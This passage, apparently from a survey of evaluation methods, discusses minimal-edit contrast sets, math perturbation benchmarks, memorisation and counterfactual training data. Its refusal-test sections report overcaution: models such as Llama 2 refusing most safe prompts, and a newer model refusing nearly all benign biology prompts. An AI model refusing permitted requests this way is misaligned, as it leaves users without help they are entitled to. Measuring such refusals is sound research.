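|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
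| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits had little effect on the two best models, while the hard edits lowered every score in the table by 14 to 28 points.

Where the simple edits did lower scores, the drop was mainly on problems that a model could have trained on. MATH has a training set and a test set, and Huang and colleagues used problems from both. The clearest case is MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, which solved 32.3% of the originals from the training set but 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits. Changing the numbers is therefore a good way to detect a model that remembers particular solutions, but a model that has learned a general method will pass even if it can't tell when the method applies.

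### The seating problem

In one of the original problems, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a round table, and the task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these are groups of neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third. The three still have to sit together, but the second presenter now has to be the one in the middle. For any three neighbours, this is true of two of the six possible orders, so the probability is

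1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated both conditions correctly, concluded that all three people must sit consecutively, and answered 1/12. That conclusion is true but ignores the order they sit in, so the model solved the original problem instead of the edited one. The edit adds only one short step, so a lack of mathematical skill is unlikely to have caused the error. However, in 20 further attempts the model answered correctly half the time, and only 30% of its errors, about three attempts, followed this pattern.

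In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model's error had even less to do with difficulty. The original problem requires all the integers that satisfy an equation, while the hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. o1-mini did the difficult part, finding the solutions 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer. In 20 more attempts it was right 75% of the time, and all five errors were of this kind.

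### How much of the fall comes from memory?

Huang and colleagues focused on problems where a model failed the hard version but solved the original or the simple one. After inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors came from applying a remembered method or assumption. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25%.

o1-mini had 56 failures of this sort. If 40% of them came from memory, that is about 22 problems. Solving all 22 would have raised its score on the hard versions from 78.5% to about 86%, roughly half of the way back to its original 94.3%. So even by Huang and colleagues' own estimate, much of the fall has another cause. The obvious one is that the hard versions are harder problems. The annotators made them so on purpose, and the researchers expected lower scores for that reason. Without scores from people on all three versions, it is hard to say how large a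 fall the extra difficulty should produce.

The estimate of 40% is also imprecise, since it rests on eight errors out of 20 and the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The causes overlap too, because a model may fall back on a familiar method when it can't find the harder one.

The models rarely erred by repeating the original answer, the usual failure on Schlegel and colleagues' football reports. o1-mini did so in 9 of its 60 errors on the hard versions. A model that reasons at length can follow the old method and get a new number, so counting repeated answers will miss much of its under-sensitivity.

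Huang and colleagues also gave the models each original problem and its solution as a worked example. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple versions from 58.4% to 83.2%, because the model only had to follow the same steps. On the hard versions, o1-mini's score didn't change, because it solved 24 problems it had failed without the example but failed 24 it had solved. The researchers attribute the losses to examples that no longer fit the edited problems. Chance probably explains some of the gains and losses, because a model's answer to the same problem can vary between attempts, as it did with the seating problem.

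### Edits that make a problem easier

If a model does worse after an edit makes a problem easier, added difficulty can't be the reason. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made minimal edits to 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

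The chameleons can't all become the same colour, though the proof takes some thought. Dividing the three starting counts by three leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the other by two, so the three remainders always differ. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder. The edited puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which equals the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

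Leading models of early 2025, including some that reason at length, did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy ones, often reusing steps from the harder solution. As a control, Malek and colleagues put 64 of the easy puzzles into new settings with the same logic, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the new settings than on the easy puzzles that resembled the famous ones, so at least part of the failure came from memory. The design combines a small edit that changes the answer with a thorough rewording that keeps the new logic but removes the resemblance to the original.

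Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, had similar results with 149 handmade variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of their 11 models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the well-known solution to the original. Prompts that gave the reasoning more structure helped but did not close the gap. Famous puzzles are an extreme case, though, because their solutions are all over the web. A model is less likely to have memorised an ordinary mathematics problem so thoroughly.

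### Has the gap closed?

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues tested models that are now about two years old. They later tested several more, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but there seem to be no published MATH-Perturb scores for the leading models of late 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap in scores between the original and hard versions has closed.

The unedited problems can no longer distinguish the best models. As of January 2026, Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard for a selection of MATH problems, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0%. Vals AI has stopped adding new models because scores are near the maximum. Models this strong should find the hard versions less difficult than o1-mini did, so a large remaining gap would be better evidence of memorization than the 2025 gap was.

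Rewording math problems alone has little effect on strong models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), it lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell further, from 58.4% to 48.9%.

Irrelevant facts do somewhat more harm. Sun and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into problems, for example that Josh runs 60 metres in each sprint. Adding one such sentence containing a number lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K from 97.4% to 95.7%, and adding twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones lowered it to 93.9%. On the much harder problems of the 2025 AIME competition, the heaviest version of the test lowered o3's score from 88.7% to 80.7%. The small model Gemma 2 2B lost over 51 points on GSM8K. Irrelevant sentences without numbers lowered accuracy less.

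Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from GSM8K problems. Models still gave the original answer 20% to 40% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of memorisation, but models may also have inferred the missing question from the rest of the problem. For example, one problem says that Josh bought a house, repaired it and raised its value, so a reader could guess that the question was about profit.

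*RIDE* (2025) tests 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on problems rewritten with the aim of making them harder. The rewriting lowered scores by an average of 21.7% of the original score, and generally by less for commercial models. As with MATH-Perturb, the added difficulty confounds this result, but *RIDE* has no simple versions for comparison. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites re-tests that controlled for leaked problems, in which only part of the drop was attributed to memorisation.

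Answer-keeping edits can also add difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses fixed rules to transform the text of mathematics problems, which avoids the ambiguity a paraphrase can introduce. The transformations include ciphers and reversed text, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. They preserve the answer, but a model has to decode the problem before solving it.

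### Refusing a word or refusing a request

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A model should refuse to help someone kill a person, but it should help a user who wants to "kill" a frozen computer program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can tell such requests apart.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a violent figure of speech. Others combine a violent verb with a harmless target, concern events in a video game, or request the definition of an alarming word. The rest ask about sensitive history, the private details of public bodies or fictional characters, and discrimination where either the group or the complaint is nonsense.

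Röttger and colleagues then minimally edited the safe prompts to make them clearly unsafe, for example by replacing the computer program with a person. The edit changes what the model should do but leaves the alarming word in place. They took the idea from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. There are only 200 unsafe prompts because each one about discrimination or privacy serves as the contrast for two safe prompts.

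Paraphrases alone would be a poor substitute. The table shows four imaginary models and the share of prompts that each would refuse.

| Imaginary model | Response to a paraphrase that keeps the alarming word | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | Unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses if it finds an alarming word | Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
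| Refuses if the request is harmful | Unchanged | 0% | 100% |

All four models look perfectly robust to the paraphrase. A paraphrase that replaced "kill" with "stop" would expose the model that relies on alarming words, but the model that answers everything would still pass. Using the safe and unsafe prompts together identifies the model that responds to meaning, but a tester also needs ordinary harmless requests to distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that relies on alarming words.

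### What the models of 2023 refused

Röttger and colleagues classified each response by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. In a partial refusal, a model might object to "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to do it. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused fully or partly. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

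| Model (2023) | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 36.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 99.5 |

A test with only safe prompts would have ranked the unguarded Mistral model first, although it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. Averaging the two halves is no better. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines them into a single error rate:

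error rate = (250/450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe prompts fully answered

By this formula, Llama 2 with its original system prompt has an error rate of 33% and the unguarded Mistral model has one of 29%, but the two models make opposite kinds of errors.

Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause of the false refusals is "lexical overfitting", meaning the models rely too much on certain words. They suggest that words such as "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training, which would make them a spurious feature like "cat" in SNLI. They couldn't check this because the training data isn't public.

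Some refusals don't fit this explanation well. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 safe prompts set in games and similar contexts, but its replies mostly acknowledged the context. In one, it declined to describe killing someone "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently interpreted the prompt correctly and still refused. GPT-4's refusals were mostly about the private details of fictional characters, and its replies sometimes noted that the character was fictional.

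A developer might want some of these refusals. Röttger and colleagues point out that users can disguise a harmful request as fiction, so refusing violent requests in fictional settings blocks an easy trick. Unlike the answer of 1/36 to the seating problem, the correct response to a borderline request depends partly on the developer's policy, so a failure on XSTest is harder to interpret than a wrong answer in mathematics.

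### Later refusal tests

More recent models still show a trade-off between refusing safe prompts and answering unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests models on 340 safe prompts and a set of unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused the fewest safe prompts, but they refused only 81.3% and 83.8% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused the most unsafe prompts, 90.9%, but did worst on the safe ones, refusing about 50% of some types.

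Researchers still use XSTest, though sometimes without its contrasts. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models on XSTest's safe prompts but took its unsafe prompts from another collection, SimpleSafetyTests. This tests for both kinds of error but loses the minimal pairs, so a difference in refusal rates could come from the topics or style of the two collections.

Free-form answers are also hard to score. In *Narration-of-Thought*, an automatic judge often recorded Anthropic's models as engaging with unsafe prompts when they had instead declined and directed the user to support services. Röttger and colleagues found the opposite mistake when they tried scoring replies by set phrases. GPT-4 helpfully answered a question about a dead hamster, but the program counted the reply as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry".

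*RefusalBench* (2026) tests newer models on biology research prompts, sorted into tiers by risk. In the standard version, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 91.7% of attempts and borderline ones in 100%. The model may be refusing by topic, with little regard to what the user wants, or Anthropic may have chosen strict limits for biology. The benign tier has only 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so the rate may not hold for benign biology questions in general.

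*RefusalBench* also presents the prompts in four alternative framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time in the standard version but 86.7% in one of the others. If the framing left the request unchanged, this is severe over-sensitivity. Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% across the framings, so it would have ranked as the most stable of the five models compared in a test that only varied the framing.

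## What a failure on a contrast set does and does not show

When a model answers a question correctly and then gets a slightly edited version wrong, the usual explanation is that it relied on a spurious feature that the edit left in place. But the edited question may also be harder than the original, have the wrong gold label or contain unusual writing. The editor may also have chosen the kind of edit that the model handles worst. Published results let us check each of these explanations, at least roughly.

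### Harder questions

Gardner and colleagues didn't want their edits to introduce new challenges, but some make a question harder. In one ROPES passage, Sue puts two cubes of sugar in her tea and Ann adds the same amount of granulated sugar to hers. In the edited version, they exchange their sugar before putting it in iced tea. For QUOREF, the editors sometimes changed a question about a person's name into one about the name of that person's father. A model that fails after such an edit may have failed only because it missed the extra step, and the same may happen on the hard versions in MATH-Perturb.

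People did about as well on the edits as on the originals for most of the datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them, but they weren't tested on BoolQ. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, report human scores for a similar set of edited BoolQ questions. They had crowd workers edit about 4,000 questions, usually to reverse the answer, which produced a set of 17,323. People got 89.0% of BoolQ's original questions right and 89.4% of the new set, while RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 68.7%.

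This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. The 89.4% is the accuracy of the majority answer from five people, and the researchers had already removed questions that their checkers disagreed about. They also asked the workers to keep editing each question until RoBERTa had little confidence in the correct answer. The experts' BoolQ edits are better evidence because they didn't involve a model. RoBERTa scored 71.1% on those, so editing questions to be hard for it probably explains little of the fall. But there is no human score for the experts' edits.

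### Wrong labels

One of the three BoolQ edits that Gardner and colleagues print as examples has a doubtful label. The passage is about *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions plans for the ninth and tenth films in the series. The original question asks whether this is the last film, and the answer is no. The edited question asks whether it is the first of multiple films, and the gold label is "yes". Since the next film is the ninth, this one seems to be the eighth, and "no" looks like the better answer. A second annotator checked the BoolQ edits, but this one remained in the dataset. A model that answered "no" would fail the whole contrast set.

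For IMDb, the human scores put a limit on how much of the model's error wrong labels can explain. The researchers disagreed with the gold label on 6.1% of the edited reviews they read. If they usually read the reviews correctly, no more than about 6% of the labels can be wrong, but the model disagreed with 15.8%. The limit is approximate because the researchers tested themselves on only about 100 reviews.

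### Unfamiliar writing

Minimal edits can produce strange sentences. One SNLI premise describes an exhausted woman riding her bicycle in a competition. To make the premise entail "A tall person on a bike", an editor changed the event to a competition "for people above 7 ft". A model might get such an example wrong because its training data contained nothing like it.

If edited texts have a style of their own, a classifier should be able to learn to recognise them. Kaushik and colleagues tested this in 2019 because they worried that a model trained on both originals and revisions might learn to tell them apart and apply separate rules to each. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier correctly identified as original or revised. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM) are simple classifiers that add up the evidence from individual words.

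| Classifier | IMDb reviews | SNLI, premise revised | SNLI, hypothesis revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SVM | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

BERT recognised revised film reviews fairly well, perhaps partly because of the mismatch that a contrast set is supposed to create. For example, if most horror films in the data get bad reviews, a glowing review of one is more likely to be a revision. But the two simple classifiers can't easily use a combination of genre and sentiment, and they still got more than two-thirds of the reviews right, so the revisions must also differ in word choice. Unfamiliar style may therefore explain some of the failures on reviews.

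On SNLI, the classifiers did little or no better at telling revised texts from originals than always answering "revised", which is right two-thirds of the time because there are two revisions for each original. Yet BERT's scores fell far more on SNLI than on reviews. With the most training data, it lost 36 points when editors revised the premise, but only 5 when they revised a film review. If style were the main cause, BERT should have lost more on the reviews, where revisions are easier to recognise. The test could miss some differences in style, though, because a classifier can detect them without beating the 66.7% baseline.

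### The choice of edits

The score on a contrast set can depend considerably on what its writers choose to test. For MATRES, the dataset about the order of events, Gardner and colleagues recorded what each edit changed. The model scored 73.2% on the original test and 63.3% on the edits. It scored 66.5% on edits that changed the order in which the text mentions the events, and 60.0% on edits that changed a word such as "once" or "before". A set made only of order edits would have shown a loss of about 7 points, and a set made only of word edits a loss of about 13. On DROP, scores on the best and worst kinds of edit differed by 20 points.

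The parsing test is the most selective. It covers one classic ambiguity, which the parser already handled badly before any editing, so the parser's failure on the edits is weak evidence of how well it parses anything else.

Choosing the edits is hardest when a dataset has no clear purpose. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no clear set of 'intended phenomena'". Another group of experts could reasonably have made quite different edits and reported a different score.

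### Reading a consistency score

Contrast consistency depends heavily on the number of questions in a set. If a model gets each question right with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets every question in a set of n right with probability

aⁿ

A model with 80% accuracy would get 64% of pairs entirely right, but only 33% of sets of five. Consistency scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

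Khashabi and colleagues use a measure that deals with this, the consensus score, from earlier work on questions about images. It looks at every group of k questions within a set and counts the share of groups that the model gets entirely right. If a set has n questions and the model answers m of them correctly, the score is

CS(k) = (number of ways to choose k from m) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

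A model that answers four of the five questions in a set correctly scores 80% on single questions, 60% on pairs and zero on the whole set. Researchers could report the score for pairs on every dataset, whatever the size of its sets, although some pairs from a large set will have the same gold label and so test less. On Khashabi and colleagues' own data, RoBERTa scored 17 points below people when k was 4.

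Small samples are another problem. The RoBERTa model that Gardner and colleagues tested on BoolQ had a consistency of 59.0%, and there are only 70 contrast sets. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 70) ≈ 0.115

or between 11 and 12 points either way. A later model would have to score over 70% before the improvement was clearly more than luck.

The published 59.0% may be the share of edited questions that the model got right together with the original, which is a much easier test than getting every question in a set right. No whole number of sets out of 70 gives 59.0%, since 41 would be 58.6% and 42 would be 60.0%, but 200 of the 339 edited questions rounds to 59.0%. The accuracies also fit this reading. If errors were independent, the model's 86.1% on the originals and 71.1% on the edits would give 61% of such pairs correct, but only about 17% of whole sets. This is only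 arithmetic from the published table, and errors that cluster in a few sets would raise the 17%. If the reading is right, though, later comparisons with the 59.0% are unfair to the newer models. Gupta and colleagues made such a comparison when they found that Flan-T5's higher accuracy on BoolQ had not brought a matching gain in consistency.

### Giving the same answer twice

Pairs with two labels seem to offer a more direct sign of under-sensitivity. If an edit turns a positive review negative and the model gets exactly one version right, it must have given both versions the same answer. The share of failed pairs is

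failed pairs = wrong originals + wrong edits − pairs with both wrong

On the 2020 IMDb contrast set, the model got 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited reviews wrong, which adds up to 22.0%. It failed 22.2% of the pairs, meaning it got at least one of the two reviews wrong. So it got both wrong in almost no pairs, and in nearly every failed pair it gave both reviews the same answer.

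The share of failed pairs can't exceed the sum of the error rates on the originals and the edits if both rates cover the same reviews. The edits come from Kaushik's 488 test reviews, but Gardner and colleagues never say whether the score on originals covers only those. The reported share exceeds the sum by about one review, which rounding or a slightly different selection could explain.

Unrelated errors would produce almost the same pattern, so it does not prove that the model used a shortcut. When a model makes few errors, two rarely fall in the same pair, whatever caused them. If the errors on originals and edits were independent, the model would get both versions wrong in only 0.062 × 0.158, or 1%, of pairs, and about 95% of the failed pairs would have one right answer and one wrong.

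A better check is to compare the reported consistency with the product of the two accuracies, which is the value expected if errors were independent. The table shows both values for four datasets with one edit per original. The products are calculated from the published scores and assume that accuracy on the original test set is the same for the examples that were edited.

| Dataset | Expected if errors are independent | Reported consistency |
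|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| UD English (parsing) | 29.8 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The parser got both versions right much less often than it would have if its errors were independent, because its answer tended to stay the same when the sentence changed. On MC-TACO, the model got both versions right slightly more often than independence would imply, so its errors tended to occur together in the same pairs, as they would if some questions were hard in both versions.

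The results for IMDb and PERSPECTRUM are close to the expected figures, but those models may still rely on shortcuts. The imaginary classifier described earlier, which falls back on a film's genre for 30% of reviews, scored 97% on the originals and 73% on the reversed reviews. The product of these scores is 70.8%, close to its actual consistency of 70%, so the check would miss this shortcut almost completely. The check works well only when a model also makes many errors on the originals.

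### Does training on revisions help?

If editors change the words that matter and leave the spurious ones alone, a model trained on both originals and revisions should learn the right features. It should then do better on new kinds of text than a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Comparing the two models tests the theory behind contrast sets, separately from any particular score.

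Early results on sentiment were encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half revised, and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. The classifiers trained on the half-revised set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 4.1 on Yelp reviews and 3.6 on tweets.

In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of positive and negative test examples, which the first tests had lacked. Training on the mixed data gave better results in all 12 comparisons, but Naive Bayes's gain on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points to 4.3, while BERT's gain on tweets rose from 3.6 to 10.2. The mixed data therefore seems to help with sentiment, though how much is uncertain.

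The results for natural language inference supported the theory less. In the follow-up, the researchers took SNLI pairs in which people had marked the words that justified the label, replaced some of the words with random ones, and trained BERT on the altered pairs. Replacing all the marked words lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 22 to 25 points. Replacing all the unmarked words lowered it by about 5 points, although the theory suggests that removing misleading words should help on new data, or at least do relatively little harm. The comparison is uneven because many of the pairs had far more marked words than unmarked ones. The experiment shows that the marked words matter, but it doesn't show that the unmarked words mislead the model.

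Khashabi and colleagues compared the cost of writing new reading comprehension questions with the cost of editing them. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs r, a group of c questions, made from one new question and its edits, costs 1 + (c − 1)r. With groups of four, a budget of 1,500 units buys 1,500 questions if edits cost as much as new questions, and 3,000 if edits cost a third as much. The researchers estimated that a new question typically costs $0.60 and an edit $0.20.

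When an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question, spending the money on edits produced models that did better on the experts' contrast set and on questions from another dataset. When the two cost the same, the proportion of edits in the training data made no difference on two of the three test sets. So most of the benefit came from having more questions. RoBERTa scored 69.3% on the experts' contrast set after training on the crowd's edited set, and 71.1% after training on a similar number of ordinary BoolQ questions. Training on both raised the score to 76.4%, but also roughly doubled the amount of training data.

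In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman found no advantage in training on revised data over the same amount of ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa on Kaushik's 8,300 SNLI pairs (1,700 originals and their revisions), on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, models trained on Kaushik's full set did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the ordinary samples. Kaushik's set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as an ordinary sample, because each revision repeats most of an existing sentence. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, which would remove the saving that Khashabi and colleagues relied on.

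### Why the edits may teach too little

Joshi and He offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, a premise might be that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make a contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label, so the model learns that it doesn't matter. But it does matter, because changing "two" to "three" would also have made a contradiction. The same process teaches the model to ignore both spurious words such as "horror" and relevant words that the editor left unchanged.

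They show this with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has some relevant features and some spurious ones:

relevant features = y × μᵣ + noise

spurious features = y × μₛ + noise

A linear model trained on ordinary data uses both relevant and spurious features, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The ideal edit reverses the label and shifts all the relevant features by −2yμᵣ, to the side of the new label. After training on originals and ideal edits, the model gives the spurious features no weight. But if the edits change only some of the relevant features, the model also gives no weight to the relevant features left unchanged. Joshi and He prove that when the edited features are a small enough part of the relevant ones, the model ends up further from the ideal than if it had been trained on the originals alone.

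They then sorted real SNLI revisions by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of one type at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on five types of revision, averaged over five runs.

| Training data (1,400 pairs) | Words swapped | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
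| Edits that swap words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Edits that replace a phrase | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type but often hurt with others. After training on insertions, the model scored 14 points lower on negation changes than after ordinary training. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type, transferred best. Results were more favourable on BoolQ, where training on swapped words raised accuracy on all four of the other types tested, though only slightly on negation.

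When Joshi and He included more types of edit without increasing the number of examples, accuracy also rose on MultiNLI, which was new text for the models. But training on revisions worked better than training on ordinary SNLI data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI after training on revisions and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, while BERT, a weaker model, did about equally well with both. This is evidence against using revisions to train still stronger models, which can learn more from ordinary examples.

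These findings are consistent with the gains on sentiment. A film review expresses its opinion in many places, so an editor has to change several of them to reverse its label, whereas changing one word is often enough to change the label of an SNLI pair. Each revised review may therefore cover more of the relevant features, although none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

Joshi and He suggest two remedies, more varied edits and better training methods, and later work has pursued both. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) proposes going beyond minimal edits to get richer training data. *PairCFR* (2024) keeps Kaushik's human revisions but trains on each original and its revisions with contrastive learning, a family of methods that teach a model which examples to represent as similar and which as different.

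### When the edits contain artifacts too

Editors can also reintroduce the artifacts that their edits are meant to remove. Kaushik and colleagues report that "no" was among the words workers most often inserted when they rewrote a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues had found the same word to be an artifact in the original SNLI. Joshi and He found that negation words were even more strongly linked to contradiction once the revisions were included.

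Models trained on the revisions learned the link. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the label. RoBERTa scored 49.6% on this test after training on the revisions and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness on this test.

Kaushik's hypothesis-only model, trained on all of SNLI, correctly labeled 53.2% of the pairs with revised hypotheses without seeing a premise, while guessing would have got about a third right. A good score on those pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model compares the two sentences. The same model did worse than guessing on the pairs with revised premises, so those pairs are a much better test.

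Huang and colleagues still recommend edited examples for testing, despite their results on training. This is reasonable, since a wrong answer to a valid edit is an error whether or not the edit would make good training data. But the training results weaken the assumption that whatever an editor leaves unchanged must be spurious. A model that fails after "two" becomes "three" may have ignored a relevant word rather than relied on an irrelevant one.

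### Have models seen the answers?

Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training, but they also published them, and language models now learn from huge collections of public text. If a model has memorised the answers to a share q of the sets, and its true consistency on the rest is c, the measured consistency is

q + (1 − q) × c

A model with a true consistency of 60% that had memorised a quarter of the sets would score 70%. A high score from a recent model could therefore reflect skill, memory or both. A low score is more informative, because having seen the edits and their answers should only raise the score.

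Seeing only the originals during training has a different effect, and this is a particular risk with IMDb. Kaushik and colleagues took all their reviews, including the 488 they used for testing, from the half of IMDb normally used for training. Gardner and colleagues then edited the same 488. A model trained on the standard IMDb data was therefore probably trained on the originals and their labels. It may do unusually well on the originals, and if it matches an edited review to its original, it may wrongly repeat the old label, which would look just like reliance on a spurious feature.

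Gupta and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. Their best score on the unedited reviews in the contrast set was 99.6%, 4.3 points higher than the same model's score on its ordinary test. People got only 94.3% of a sample of these reviews right. The simplest explanation is that the model had trained on them, though Gupta and colleagues don't say so. The best score on the edited reviews was 95.7%, so memory of the originals can't have done much harm there. It is harder to tell whether memory of the edits raised that score. New edits of the same reviews, kept private, would help to find out. The experts took about seven minutes per review in 2020, so editing 200 would take about 24 hours.
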